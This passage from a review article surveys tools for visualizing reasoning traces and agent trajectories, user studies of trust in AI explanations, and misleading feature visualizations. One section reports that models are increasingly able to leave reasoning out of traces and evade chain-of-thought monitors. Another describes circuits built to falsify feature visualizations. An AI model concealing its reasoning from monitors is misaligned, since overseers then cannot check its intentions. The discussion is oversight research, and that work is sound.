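(6) Add up sales -------------------+
```

In the full log, 412 rows of sales data would separate the second failed lookup from the third. The graph puts all three in one box and shows that the agent returned to the same failed lookup and then answered anyway, which gives a reader good reason to ask where the total came from. Opening the box for step 5 shows the mistake, which is that the file is from 2025.

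TraceView, the tool by Sajadi and colleagues, would also let a user label the links between steps. For example, a user could mark step 3 as a "repetition" of step 2, the search result in step 4 as leading to a "misinterpretation" in step 5, and the error in step 7 as having "no influence" on step 8. Filtering for such labels would isolate the suspicious parts of a much longer run.

The graph has limits even here. Its arrows show the order of the steps rather than their causes, so the arrow into the answer comes from step 7 although the total came from step 6. The graph would also have the same shape if the archived file had been the right one. With only eight steps, a careful reader could find the mistake just as easily in the log.

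Five researchers who tried TraceView gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for scanning trajectories. Their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5, and they asked for short summaries on the boxes instead of codes such as "T0".

### ReTrace and the phases of reasoning

ReTrace, built by Felder and colleagues, divides a reasoning trace into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, refining and checking it, and giving the final answer. Each phase has subphases such as "try alternative" and "abandonment". The scheme comes from an earlier analysis of DeepSeek-R1, one of the few models at the time that exposed its whole trace.

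The program cuts the trace at line breaks and sends the numbered lines to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which groups consecutive lines into phases and summarizes them. The program then reattaches the original lines. Users can choose between two layouts. In Space-Filling Nodes, four blocks fill the screen, and clicking one opens its subphases and then the original text. The blocks start at the same size, so a phase of two lines looks as important as one of two hundred. The Sequential Timeline runs from left to right and makes each phase's width proportional to its number of steps, so short phases can be hard to see or click.

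One example in the paper is a problem about Betty, who is saving for a $100 wallet. The model reaches the right answer, $5, in the second phase of its trace. It then recalculates the sum, rereads the question and solves an equation, getting the same result each time. ReTrace makes this repetition obvious, but it labels the recalculation and the rereading "correction", which it defines as fixing an assumption or calculation. There was nothing to fix, so "re-examine" would have been the right label. Someone who skimmed the labels would think the model had found and fixed mistakes.

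Felder and colleagues tested the layouts with 18 people. Each person examined three traces, one in each layout and one as raw text.

| Measure | Raw text | Space-Filling Nodes | Sequential Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of strategy summary (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share spent on checking (median, percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| People who found where the model became confident | 11 | 13 | 8 |
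| Ease of the task (median, 1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

The largest difference is the least informative, because both layouts displayed the share spent on checking and participants only had to read it off. The better summaries suggest that the layouts help people grasp a model's overall strategy. However, participants were worse at finding a particular step with the timeline than with raw text. Some of those errors may be defensible, since four people using the layouts chose an earlier step, in the phase where the model had first solved the problem. Task times did not differ significantly. The problems were easy, and harder ones might have given people more reason to study the trace.

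### ReasoningLens and automatic error checks

A model may abandon one approach and start another, and a sequence of phases shows such branches poorly. *REASONINGLENS* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates strategy from execution. Strategic moves include dividing a problem into parts, backing out of a failed approach and checking a result. Within each move, execution covers recalling a fact, applying a procedure or stating an intermediate result.

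ReasoningLens cuts the trace at phrases that often signal a change of direction, such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively". A language model groups the pieces into larger nodes and connects them in a tree. A user can see from the tree that the reasoning model abandoned two approaches, and open a node to read the algebra only when it matters.

The system also checks for errors. One module processes the trace in parts while keeping a compressed memory of earlier parts, another uses external tools to check doubtful claims, and a third suggests fixes. The system can combine many traces into a profile of a model's behavior, such as how reliably it corrects itself.

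To test the error checks, Zhang and colleagues built LensBench, a set of 130 traces. GPT-5.4 filtered out traces that already contained errors, then inserted errors into the rest by rewriting passages, and people reviewed the results. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for the strongest and weakest of the five models they tried inside ReasoningLens.

| Type of error | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-32B |
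|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content | 98.5 | 89.9 |
| Overthinking | 87.0 | 81.3 |
| Formal, such as arithmetic or syntax | 86.0 | 46.2 |
| Wrong knowledge | 65.1 | 39.0 |
| Faulty logic | 60.3 | 34.6 |
| All types | 82.3 | 66.3 |

Detecting logical errors matters most for reasoning, but the overall scores don't show how poorly the models do it. Even the best model found only 48.2 percent of these errors, so users cannot assume that an unmarked node is sound. Inserted errors may also be easier to detect than natural ones, because a rewritten passage can clash with the text around it. GPT-5.4 drew the reference diagrams and people then reviewed them, so the best model's similarity score of 72.3 partly measures agreement with another language model.

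### Hippo and editable reasoning

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which lets users change a model's reasoning before it answers. Hippo displays a trace from DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics. For a question about where to travel in spring, one branch might cover beaches, with smaller branches for Miami and for quieter places. Users can edit, delete or add branches.

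GPT-4o builds the tree by marking topics and subtopics in the original text. It also flags places where the trace contains a guess about something the user knows, such as a budget, and Hippo pauses there to show the user a question. An early version paused at every node, which required too much attention. Hippo now skips questions that closely resemble earlier ones. When the user finishes, Hippo replaces the model's reasoning with the edited text and prompts the model for an answer. Hovering over a sentence in the answer highlights the related parts of the tree.

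Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain-text version that they could also edit. They worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who takes advantage of their hospitality, and rated nine statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement about | Plain text | Hippo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
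| Layout | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| Awareness of assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in one's decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Future use | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
| Useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| Satisfaction with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| Caution when reading the answer | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

Only the first two results would remain significant under the Holm correction for multiple tests, and these are the two that the design addresses most directly. The evidence that people got better answers is much weaker.

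Participants rarely edited the tree unless Hippo asked them something, and nobody collapsed a branch while the tree was growing. One participant said he knew he could edit the plain-text version but didn't know where to start. Hippo's questions probably contributed much of the sense of control, and a tool could ask such questions without drawing a tree. But one participant began to doubt the model because it needed so much confirmation.

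### Aligning repeated runs

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time with the same instructions. To find out why, a developer has to compare several runs. Matching them by step number doesn't work, because one run may read the right file in step 3 and another in step 14, after a detour.

*InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) aligns runs by what the agents have found out. Its "information nodes" are milestones such as "has the exchange rate", which are the same whether the agent got the rate from a website or a script. The system is for teams of agents with an orchestrator, a central agent that instructs the others.

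The program keeps only the orchestrator's messages because they show the plan with less clutter. It computes an embedding for each message and cuts the run wherever the similarity between neighboring messages falls below a threshold. For example, if the similarities between five successive messages are 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.88 and the threshold is 0.60, it cuts between the third and fourth messages. A language model summarizes each segment, and the program merges similar summaries into candidate milestones. The developer can rename, split, merge or delete these milestones before a language model determines which runs reached each one.

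A flow diagram then connects the milestones, with thicker bands where more runs took the same path. Green bands mark transitions that succeeded, orange those that failed at first but later succeeded, and red those that failed without recovery. Selecting a band lines up the actions of the different runs at that stage, and another click opens the raw log.

In the case study, an expert examined five failed attempts by Magentic-One, a Microsoft agent system, to rebalance an investment portfolio. The diagram showed that the runs failed at different milestones. Some kept searching websites for market prices, while others switched to writing a script and got further. The raw log showed why the searches stalled: a website had blocked the browsing agent with a test to keep out automated visitors, and the agent kept trying. The expert suggested that the orchestrator should detect such stalls and change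 strategy sooner.

This explanation is convincing because it rests on the original log as well as the summaries. However, the expert had helped design the system, and the case included no fully successful run for comparison. Five other experts later worked through the same case. They praised the workflow and rated its mental demand low, at 2.8 on a seven-point scale, but the study did not compare the system with another tool or measure whether they found the right causes.

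Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may also misjudge whether a run reached a milestone. The method depends on runs having enough in common. For an open-ended task, broad milestones may hide the important difference between runs, and narrow ones may appear in only one run.

### Software agents as phase graphs

Graphectory Viewer is for agents that repair software, whose actions are regular enough for rules to label. The rules classify each action as localization (finding the fault), patching, validation or general work, depending on context. For example, running a test before any edit counts as localization, because the agent is still looking for the fault, but running the same test after an edit counts as validation.

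The program merges identical actions into one node, as in the sales example, and colors each node by phase, using two colors if the node belongs to two phases. Clicking a node opens the agent's thoughts, commands and results for each occurrence of the action. Another panel shows when the agent viewed or edited each file. For large collections of runs, a flow diagram shows how runs move between phases, so a user can check whether failed runs tend to skip validation.

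On average, the graphs have 34.5 nodes for the 35,664 lines of raw text. Merging repeated actions shrinks a graph by only 14.7 percent on average, so it explains little of this reduction. Most of the reduction comes from hiding the text inside the nodes until the reader opens them. The reader has far less to scan at first but may still have to open many nodes to understand a failure.

Jyu and colleagues gave five people ten minutes with each of two viewers, Graphectory Viewer and a command-line viewer. The participants had to search 25 runs for ones with certain properties, such as repeating a command at least 20 times or containing a thought longer than 700 characters. They gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with the command-line viewer and 21 out of 25 with Graphectory Viewer.

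The gap is very large, but the test strongly favored the graphs. All participants used the command-line viewer first, and several tasks involved finding what the graph encodes, such as repeated commands, which a short script could have counted. No task required participants to explain why an agent failed, which is what developers usually want to know. Jyu and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and mention both the fixed order and the choice of tasks.

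### Stepping into a run

Monitoring an agent during a run can reveal a mistake before the agent wastes hours on it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows several agents as figures at desks in a pixel-art office. Users can open a desk to see a live feed of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, a timeline of how long each part took, a terminal and the files the agent has produced.

In the sales example, a person who saw the agent open the 2025 file could send a message that interrupts the current turn and redirects the agent. AgentGUI also lets the person rewrite the task, in which case the agent reads the new version after finishing its turn, or hand the work to a stronger model. A language model can also act as an automatic manager that splits the task into criteria, checks each against the transcript and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing.

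Eight people answered questions about finished runs, using AgentGUI for one run and the agent software's own dashboard for another. Half started with AgentGUI. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, or 38 percent less time (p = 0.023). Their accuracy was 93 percent with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard, though one score of 50 percent with the dashboard contributed to that gap. The study is small but better controlled than the Graphectory test.

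A second experiment tested the automatic manager on a task that required 15 output files. After one audit, the completion rate rose for all four sizes of model, with 50 runs each:

| Size of the agent's model | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The scoring program checked only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right. The agents also got another chance to work after the audit, so simply telling them to continue might have produced some of the gain. Neither experiment tested having a person redirect a live run, the feature that distinguishes AgentGUI from a viewer. Zhao and colleagues leave that test for later work.

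### How well models locate errors

People would have less need to search a graph if a language model could reliably find the faulty step in a raw trajectory. TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark, tests this ability. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), it contains 143 real trajectories on information retrieval and software engineering, each with about 32 spans (recorded operations) and with errors marked by people. In the paper's test of GPT-4o as a judge, the model came within two steps of the marked error in 18 percent of the trajectories but never named the exact step.

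Newer models still miss many errors when they receive the whole record at once. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (May 2026) reports that the six leading models in the original TRAIL tests located at most 54.6 percent of errors and that newer ones did no better. On a stricter measure, which also requires identifying the type of error, the result was 23.9 percent for information retrieval and 5.1 percent for software.

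The same paper presents a method that checks one span at a time, using a short, focused prompt for each. It located 82.3 percent of the errors in information retrieval and 86.0 percent in software. The stricter scores were 61.6 and 63.8 percent, respectively. Splitting the record seems to help models as much as people. These results predate the models released later in 2026.

In the sales example, the first visible failure is in step 2, but the mistake that ruined the answer is in step 5. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tests whether a method can find the critical step, meaning the mistake that caused the failure, in failed runs from seven datasets. Its own method found that step 34.1 percent of the time, compared with 25.7 percent when the same model just read the run. On a set of difficult software tasks averaging about 120 steps, the method's accuracy was 24.4 percent. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that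 the older Claude Sonnet 4 had an F1 score of 16.2 out of 100 on locating wrong steps in coding runs.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) adds a larger test with more than 1,400 real runs, in which people verified where the first mistake occurred. Until models do well on such tests, a model's red mark on a trajectory is best used as a suggestion of where to start reading.

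### What a trace can leave out

Even a perfectly labeled diagram of a reasoning trace shows only what the model wrote. The model may have computed its answer in another way, or settled on it before writing the reasons. Felder and colleagues say that ReTrace does not establish whether a trace matches the underlying process. Researchers need tools that examine activations, such as attribution graphs, to get evidence about the computation itself.

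Written reasoning is still useful for oversight. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that monitors can search a model's reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave, but warns that this opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehavior will go unnoticed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at leaving something out of a trace when told to. A short, tidy trace may therefore mean that the problem was easy or that the model did much of the work without writing it down, and the diagram would look the same in both cases.

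An editable trace lets researchers partly test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They can delete or change one step, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was using that text. If it doesn't, the step may have had no effect on the answer, or the model may have repeated the work without writing it down. Hippo's users regularly make such changes, but they usually also add new information about themselves, so a different answer doesn't show that the original reasoning mattered.

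The full trace often isn't available. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what AI companies offered in May 2026. OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but some of its models left the reasoning out by default. A diagram made from a summary depends on how one model summarized the reasoning and how another labeled the summary, and nobody outside the company can check the summary against the original reasoning.

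Some parts of an agent's trajectory don't depend on the agent's account of itself. In the sales example, the file system produced the "file not found" error. The agent's thought that it had found "the March file" is only a claim, and a label such as "misinterpretation" is another model's judgment of that claim. A trajectory viewer could draw these three kinds of information differently, so that readers can see at a glance what software recorded, what the agent wrote and what another model added.

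## Tests of whether the pictures help people

Developers usually offer one of five kinds of evidence that a visual tool works, and each supports a different claim. Suppose a team has built a view of a model's features to find out why the model refuses harmless requests. The team could evaluate the view in any of these ways:

| Evidence | In this example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
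| Usage scenario | The team describes a fictional analyst who finds the cause | The tool has the necessary functions | Whether real users would find the cause |
| Expert case study | An expert explores a real model with the tool | Someone can reach a plausible finding | Whether the finding is right |
| Opinion survey | Users rate the tool from 1 to 5 | People like it | Whether they understand the model better |
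| Controlled task | One group uses the tool, another uses a plain list, and both answer questions with known answers | Accuracy and speed on those questions | Whether the questions resemble real work |
| Improved model | The team acts on a finding, and wrong refusals become rarer | The finding was useful | Whether anyone needed the tool to make it |

The first three are by far the most common. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* reports that all 52 papers it reviewed included a scenario or case study, and 34 reported users' opinions. Only eight measured how well people performed, and 19 described or measured what happened to the model after someone acted on a finding. Papers typically presented one to three successes, often on familiar datasets, and some counted rediscovering a known pattern as validation. The review likens such a success to an existence proof, which shows that a tool can help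 but not that it helps on average. The review covers papers only up to 2022, and the largest group (20 of the 52) deals with convolutional networks, a design used mainly for images. But many of the newer evaluations in earlier sections follow the same pattern.

A widely quoted figure for explainable AI as a whole is even lower, at 0.7 percent. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers and found 128 with a human study. This is probably a large underestimate, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", perhaps the most common term. An earlier survey they cite examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five involved users. Suh and colleagues' criticisms of the studies they read are more useful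 than their count. Some studies had only two or three experts, many used students in place of the intended users, and some asked little more than whether people found the method explainable.

Researchers rely on weak evidence for practical reasons. Building a tool takes up much of a project, experts are scarce, and the experts who helped with the design are the easiest to recruit for the evaluation. A controlled task needs known correct answers, which nobody has for most of a model's internals. Improving a foundation model may require an expensive training run and access to its parameters.

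Even when a model improves, it can be unclear how much the visualization tool helped. Wu and colleagues mention that Zeiler and Fergus used visualization to win the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an image recognition contest. The win shows that their final model was good, but not how much the pictures improved it.

### ELIA and prior experience

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application meant to make interpretability results readable for non-specialists. Its three pages all analyze a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The first shows a heatmap of how much each input token influenced each output token. The second compares the prompt's activations with "function vectors", which are average activations for kinds of task such as translation or naming capitals. The third shows a circuit graph of features. A vision-language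 model receives the image of each display and a summary of the main numbers, then writes a plain-language explanation.

The study combined ratings, a quiz and interviews. Eighteen computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models, spent about an hour using all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions on each. Average scores were 95 percent for novices, 98 percent for intermediate users and 100 percent for experts. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the system made the subject more accessible to beginners.

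Nearly everyone got nearly everything right, so the quiz may have been easy. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of experience. The paper reports no comparison group that used ELIA without the written explanations, so we can't tell from the scores whether the explanations helped. In the interviews, students said the main circuit graph could be overwhelming, and they often relied on the person running the session for context.

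The ratings are more informative about the design. Students preferred the function-vector and circuit pages to the heatmap page (p = 0.006). The heatmap's median rating for ease of use was 3 out of 5, although heatmaps are among the oldest displays in the field. A three-dimensional PCA plot got a median of 5 for clarity, but that rating doesn't measure whether the plot is accurate.

ELIA also splits each written explanation into separate claims and checks them against the data. Of 667 claims, 628 passed. One claim was that the word "The" had an average influence of 0.16 because it set a formal tone. The program marked the whole claim as verified because the number was above a threshold, but the program had no evidence about tone.

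### Trust without better answers

Larger experiments have tested how people use a model's written reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the US law school admission test. Everyone could consult an AI system. One group saw only its answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and the third saw a full reasoning trace and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI got five of the ten right, which gave participants good reason to check its answers.

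| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of that number | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Confidence in own answers, 0 to 100 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 |

The clearest comparison is between the first two groups, which both used GPT-5. The summary raised people's trust in the AI, but it did not raise the number of problems they solved or significantly change their confidence in their own answers.

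The full-trace group did significantly worse, but it used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but their explanations could have differed in quality. The extra button is another possible cause. This group also overestimated its score the most, because its estimates matched the other groups' while its results were lower.

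Participants who described themselves as better at planning and checking their thinking with AI overestimated their scores slightly more. If people judge their own checking this poorly, a survey in which they say a tool helped them understand a model is weak evidence that it did.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could not easily check the answers themselves. High-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly solved problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and each of the five conditions had 25 people. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

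| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.4% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Their results fit the first claim poorly, since the trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. The trace also led to as many right judgments as the two-sided arguments did. But people accepted fewer wrong answers with the two-sided arguments, which matters most when a mistake would be serious.

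The differences are also uncertain. With about 200 judgments per condition, the 95 percent interval for the 6.6-point gain over no explanation runs from about −3 to 16 points. The true interval is probably wider because each person made eight judgments.

Other results are mixed too. According to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026), highlighting parts of a reasoning trace can help people recognize correct answers but can also make wrong ones more persuasive. The effect of drawing the reasoning as a graph depends on the type of task. Conklin and North plan to test their own workspace by measuring separately whether people understand how the reasoning fits together and whether they accept wrong advice or reject good advice. The second measure would have been useful in evaluating Hippo, the editable reasoning tree, because its users felt more in control but may not have got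 better answers.

### Highlighted words and features

Studies of attention and feature views are smaller and rely more on opinion. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles by type of study. For each article, a model suggested a label and gave its probability. The experts saw the abstract either as plain text or with attention weights shown by background color, text brightness or bars under the words.

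The experts rated the predicted probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness with every display. They rated the highlighted words around 3 at most, and often closer to 2. Bars got the lowest ratings, although people can compare lengths more precisely than shades. For example, background color averaged 2.58 for systematic reviews, while bars averaged 1.75. Bars may have made the text harder to read, and precise comparison is of little use to someone who only wants to know where to look.

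The low ratings don't settle the attention dispute. The weights came from the model's last layer and were averaged over all its heads, and the averaging could have hidden a useful head. The experts may also have had little need for highlights, because they could read the abstract and the model was usually right. Most important, Carvallo and colleagues report how helpful the experts found the highlights, not whether the experts classified more accurately with them.

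There is even less evidence for features. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lists a model's features with the error rate on texts that activate each one. A developer could sort by error rate to find concepts the model handles badly. Five doctoral students in interpretability or explainability, all familiar with sparse autoencoders, took part in a pilot study of the tool's usability and how to improve it. This is a sensible early test, but it can't show that the tool finds real faults faster than a search through the errors would. DECODE's developers did measure accuracy, but they found that an expert working with its classifier did barely better than automatic scores alone.

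### A convincing picture of the wrong thing

Sometimes people read a picture correctly but draw the wrong conclusion because the picture misrepresents the model. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this for feature visualizations, the synthetic images researchers use to see what a unit in an image model responds to. To make one, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. If the result is full of feathers, a researcher may conclude that the unit detects feathers.

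The team built a small circuit that breaks this link. Its output unit can receive a signal from either a feather detector or a donut detector. A classifier passes the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for synthetic images, including the initial noise. The program therefore draws a donut, although the unit responds to feathers in ordinary photographs. When the researchers added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, they could replace all of the layer's visualizations, while accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method, which needs no classifier, made all 512 units in one layer of another network produce nearly the same picture.

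Such tampering is probably rare, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They compared the activations from synthetic images of a class, such as "cat", with those from real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

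This is good evidence that the synthetic images take a different route through the network, but weaker evidence that they show the wrong object. An image could take an unusual route and still contain recognizable cat features. The test also covered only last-layer units in one network.

The paper's mathematical argument is more general. A feature visualization shows the input with the highest activation, and sometimes the one with the lowest, but reveals little about how the unit responds to other inputs. Suppose two units both have an activation of 0 for a black image and 1 for a white one, but for a mid-gray image one has 0.1 and the other 0.9. Their visualizations are identical, so nobody could use them to tell the units apart. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the same problem applies to neural networks in general unless one already knows a lot about the function the unit computes.

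They recommend using feature visualizations to explore a model, not to confirm a hypothesis, and always with other methods, such as looking at real images that activate the unit. Real images can mislead too, because someone can manipulate a network to change which images activate a unit most.

An intervention would expose the false picture, because switching off the tampered unit would affect the network's results on photographs of feathers but not of donuts. Eidt and Feldhus attribute the field's shift toward interventions partly to the attention dispute and to earlier tests of image heatmaps. In their own interventions for ELIA, switching off the features and paths in its circuit graphs changed the model's output probabilities much more than switching off random ones did. This supports the claim that the graphs show parts that matter to the output, but it doesn't show that those parts are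 labeled correctly.

Language-model features have a similar problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on newly generated texts that should activate them. Eight features had a sensitivity of zero even though their descriptions scored above 0.9 on automated interpretability. The way the generated passages began may explain three of these failures. The other five suggest that a dashboard can look coherent even when the feature does not activate on new examples of the same apparent concept.

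### When the reader is an AI system

The vision-language model that writes ELIA's explanations must first read ELIA's charts, and AI agents increasingly analyze data and models without a person watching. In *Does visualization help AI understand data?*, Li, Sun and Wattenberg (2025) tested whether charts help AI models too. They generated 1,200 small datasets, each with one of three patterns: several clusters, a parabola or an outlier. They then asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe each dataset under five conditions, for a total of 12,000 trials. The models received the numbers alone, the numbers with a blank image, the numbers with a wrong scatterplot, the numbers with the correct scatterplot, or the correct scatterplot alone.

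Correct plots helped the models, especially with harder patterns. When the data had four or five clusters, GPT-4.1 was at least 2.3 times as likely to give the right number if it had the correct plot, and Claude was at least 1.7 times as likely. A blank image didn't help, so the gain came from the chart's content.

Wrong plots hurt the models' answers the most. For the parabolas, a misleading straight-line plot led to less than half as many correct descriptions as any other condition. In the cluster task, the plot and the numbers were in the same prompt, but the models pointed out the mismatch in only 7 of 800 trials. Correct plots sometimes misled them too. On the hardest parabolas, Claude mentioned a logarithmic, logistic or sigmoid curve in 25 percent of its answers with only the numbers and in 91 percent with the correct plot.

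The experiment was a proof of concept with simple synthetic data, and both models are now old and could not use tools. An agent that can write code could run a clustering algorithm on the numbers, so it might gain little from a plot. In two of the three tasks, a third AI model judged the answers, and people checked only about a tenth of its judgments.

The results therefore don't show that agents would benefit from attention heatmaps or attribution graphs, which are much harder to read than a scatterplot. The agents in *Would this change your answer?* gained nothing from interpretability results. The risk from a misleading chart does seem likely to carry over. If a t-SNE map shows a gap that isn't in the data, an agent may report the gap as a finding even when it has the original embeddings. A tool for agents should at least supply the underlying values and require a calculation before the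 agent relies on a visual pattern.

The blank and mismatched charts would also be good controls in studies with people. In a test of a feature view, for example, half the participants could unknowingly receive a version with the activating examples shuffled among the features. If they were just as confident as everyone else and gave the same explanations, they would have found the view convincing without learning anything about the features from it.
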